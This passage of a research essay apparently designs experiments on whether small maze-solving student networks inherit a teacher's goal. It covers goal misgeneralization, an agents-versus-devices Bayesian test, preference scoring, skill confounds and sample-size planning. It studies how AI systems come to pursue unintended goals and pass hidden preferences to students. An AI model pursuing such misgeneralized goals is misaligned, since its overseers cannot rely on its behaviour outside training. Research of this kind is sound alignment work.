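The probes mainly use the place where a walk ends. A statistical test can use every step. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg, introduced the comparison between agents, which pursue goals, and devices, which follow fixed rules. If both explanations are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a path τ came from an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

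Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $p_{\text{dev}}$ are the path's average probabilities over many goals and many devices. In the grid world where Langosco and colleagues computed them, each goal R in the set $\mathcal{R}$ was to reach one particular square, and all goals had equal weight, as did all devices d in the set $\mathcal{D}$. To allow for mistakes, they assumed that the system takes a random move with probability ε and otherwise does what its goal or rule requires. Since ε is unknown, they averaged over all its values:

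$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon, \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid d)\, d\varepsilon$$

A device in this calculation observes only whether the next square in the direction of its last move is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. If a device is a table that assigns one of four moves to each of these four observations, there are 4⁴ = 256 devices.

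A small example shows how the comparison works. Suppose the grid has 300 possible goals, and the mouse walks up a straight corridor to a dead end. Only one goal in 300 predicts the whole walk. But any device that goes up when the square ahead is empty predicts it too, and a quarter of all devices do that. Mistakes are equally unlikely under both explanations, so the probability of an agent is

$$\frac{1/300}{1/300 + 1/4} \approx 0.013$$

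If the mouse instead winds through a maze, it must move up at some empty squares and left at others. No device can match all of those moves, but the right goal still explains them, so the agent explanation soon becomes far more probable.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path. The table gives negative logarithms of the two averages, so a lower value means a more probable path.

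| Path | −log p(agent average) | −log p(device average) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until the path meets a familiar route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is (robust policy) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

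The test clearly separates the wrong goal from the lost skill. If the logarithms are natural, the misgeneralizing path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent average than under the device average. The result for the capability failure is less clear, and its rounded logarithms would give a probability of about 0.05 instead of 0.0674.

The same calculation can also rank a student's possible goals. After the student takes a path, the probability of each goal is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability of the path under that goal. A single walk to the top left can't distinguish "reach the corner" from "reach this square because the cheese is near it". The experimenter should therefore compare goals that apply to every maze, such as "the corner" and "the cheese, wherever it is", and multiply the path probabilities under each goal across many mazes.

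The four results are weaker support than they may seem, because a script generated the paths, not a trained network. The script's misgeneralizing policy always takes a shortest path, but a student will make mistakes and sometimes change direction.

The devices are also too simple to represent surface copying. A student that copies its teacher's turns can see the whole maze, so its walks may fit a goal better than they fit any rule about the square ahead, and the test would then classify it as an agent. A better set of devices would include networks trained on the same demonstrations that see only the few squares around the mouse. These networks could learn local habits but couldn't plan a long detour. If a student's walks in the probes fitted a goal much better than they fitted these networks, surface copying would be a poor explanation.

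The choice of weights matters too. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which compares its own measure with Orseau's, describes giving all goals equal weight or giving a goal with description length l the weight $2^{-\lambda l}$, where λ is a constant. With λ = 1, adding 10 bits to a goal's description cuts its starting weight to about a thousandth. The second option therefore favors "the corner" over "the corner, unless the cheese is within three steps", even though the more complicated goal may describe some students better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful set of weights is generally hard to define.

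Even a perfect version of the test would show only that a student pursues a goal, not where the goal came from, so it would supplement the two-teacher control but couldn't replace it.

### Do such small networks have goals?

One objection to the whole experiment is that a small maze network may have no goal for a student to inherit. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a study of the network that Mini and colleagues had examined, gives this objection some support. Many channels (grids of internal values) in the network's last convolutional layer have a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese is in the 5-by-5 region where it lay in training, these signals lead to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often lead to the top right instead. The network may therefore contain only direction signals, with nothing that deserves to be called a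 goal.

Under the behavioral definition of a goal, the network pursues the corner if the signals lead around unfamiliar walls to that same corner. The objection has more force against extending the results to systems that represent their goals explicitly and plan how to reach them. Showing that a student inherits direction signals provides little evidence about whether a student would inherit the goals of such a system.

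There is also evidence that small maze agents have more than isolated reflexes. Brown and Young gave each object a score s and assumed that an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Fitting scores to an agent's choices works only if the choices are consistent with one another. If an agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds multiply to (7/3) × 4 ≈ 9.3, so it should choose A over C about 90% of the time. The agents tested this way had trained with only one object per maze, so nothing in their training required consistent choices. Yet the scores predicted most of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

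Students of these agents could take the same test. Comparing a student's scores with its teacher's over many objects would show how much of the teacher's whole set of preferences the student inherited. Cheese in the Corner can't show this because it offers only one choice.

### Equal scores, unequal skill

Two groups of students can score equally well on ordinary corner mazes but differ in skill on the probes, and that difference can be mistaken for an inherited goal. Suppose both groups solve 99% of ordinary mazes. In the probes with long detours, the corner-seeker's students reach the corner 72% of the time and the cheese-seeker's students 48%. In the twin mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, they reach it 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. Assume that a student reaches the corner in a probe only if it also solved the twin. Then, among probes whose twin they solved, both groups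 go to the corner 80% of the time (72/90 and 48/60), so they differ in skill but have the same preference.

Matching scores on the training mazes would not have revealed this. A student's skill has to be measured in a maze with the same walls and starting point as the probe. Even then, the twin mazes are an imperfect check, because a student might be able to reach the corner only when it can see cheese there.

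The measure of skill can also mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the average length of an attempt, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They point out that an agent can be fully capable in most mazes but get stuck in the rest, which could give it a median of 4 steps but an average of 200, worse than random. They also note that random movement usually reaches an object before time runs out, so the share of mazes solved is a poor measure of skill if the time limit is generous. For the students, it would be best to report both the share of twin mazes solved and the length of the successful paths, separately for each detour length.

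### Many mazes, few students

Testing one student in a million mazes takes little compute, but the resulting percentage describes only that student, however precise it looks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 levels for every pair of objects. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing that agent on more levels would not have shown that it was an exception. The students of Dang and colleagues' deleting teacher also varied widely between training runs.

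How much of a goal students inherit can also depend on how their teacher was trained. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of a preference from the end to the start of a teacher's training documents, the teacher stayed about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Two corner-seeking teachers that behave alike might therefore pass on different amounts of their goal.

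Suppose an experiment has T teachers of one kind, S students per teacher and L test mazes per student. If p is the average corner rate, the standard error of that rate is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{TS} + \frac{p(1-p)}{TSL}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ measures how much the students' average rate varies from teacher to teacher, and $\sigma_S$ how much students of the same teacher vary. More mazes shrink only the last term. Let $\sigma_T$ be 10 points, $\sigma_S$ 15 points and p 80%:

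| Teachers of each kind | Students per teacher | Mazes per student | Standard error of one group's rate | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 18.0 points | 25.5 points |
| 25 | 4 | 250 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |

The second design, with more students, needs a quarter as many test runs, yet its estimate is about seven times as precise. It would detect a true difference of 10 points about 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, while that difference would be too small for the first design to detect. Pairing teachers that started from the same weights might reduce the numbers needed, but only if shared starting weights make their students more alike.

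The second design requires 50 teachers and 200 students for the main comparison alone. That is a lot of training for a toy experiment, but it is feasible in small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents using a simplified maze, which cut the time per run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. Cheese in the Corner has larger mazes, so its teachers may take longer to train. It would help to measure $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ in a small pilot before deciding how many teachers and students to train.
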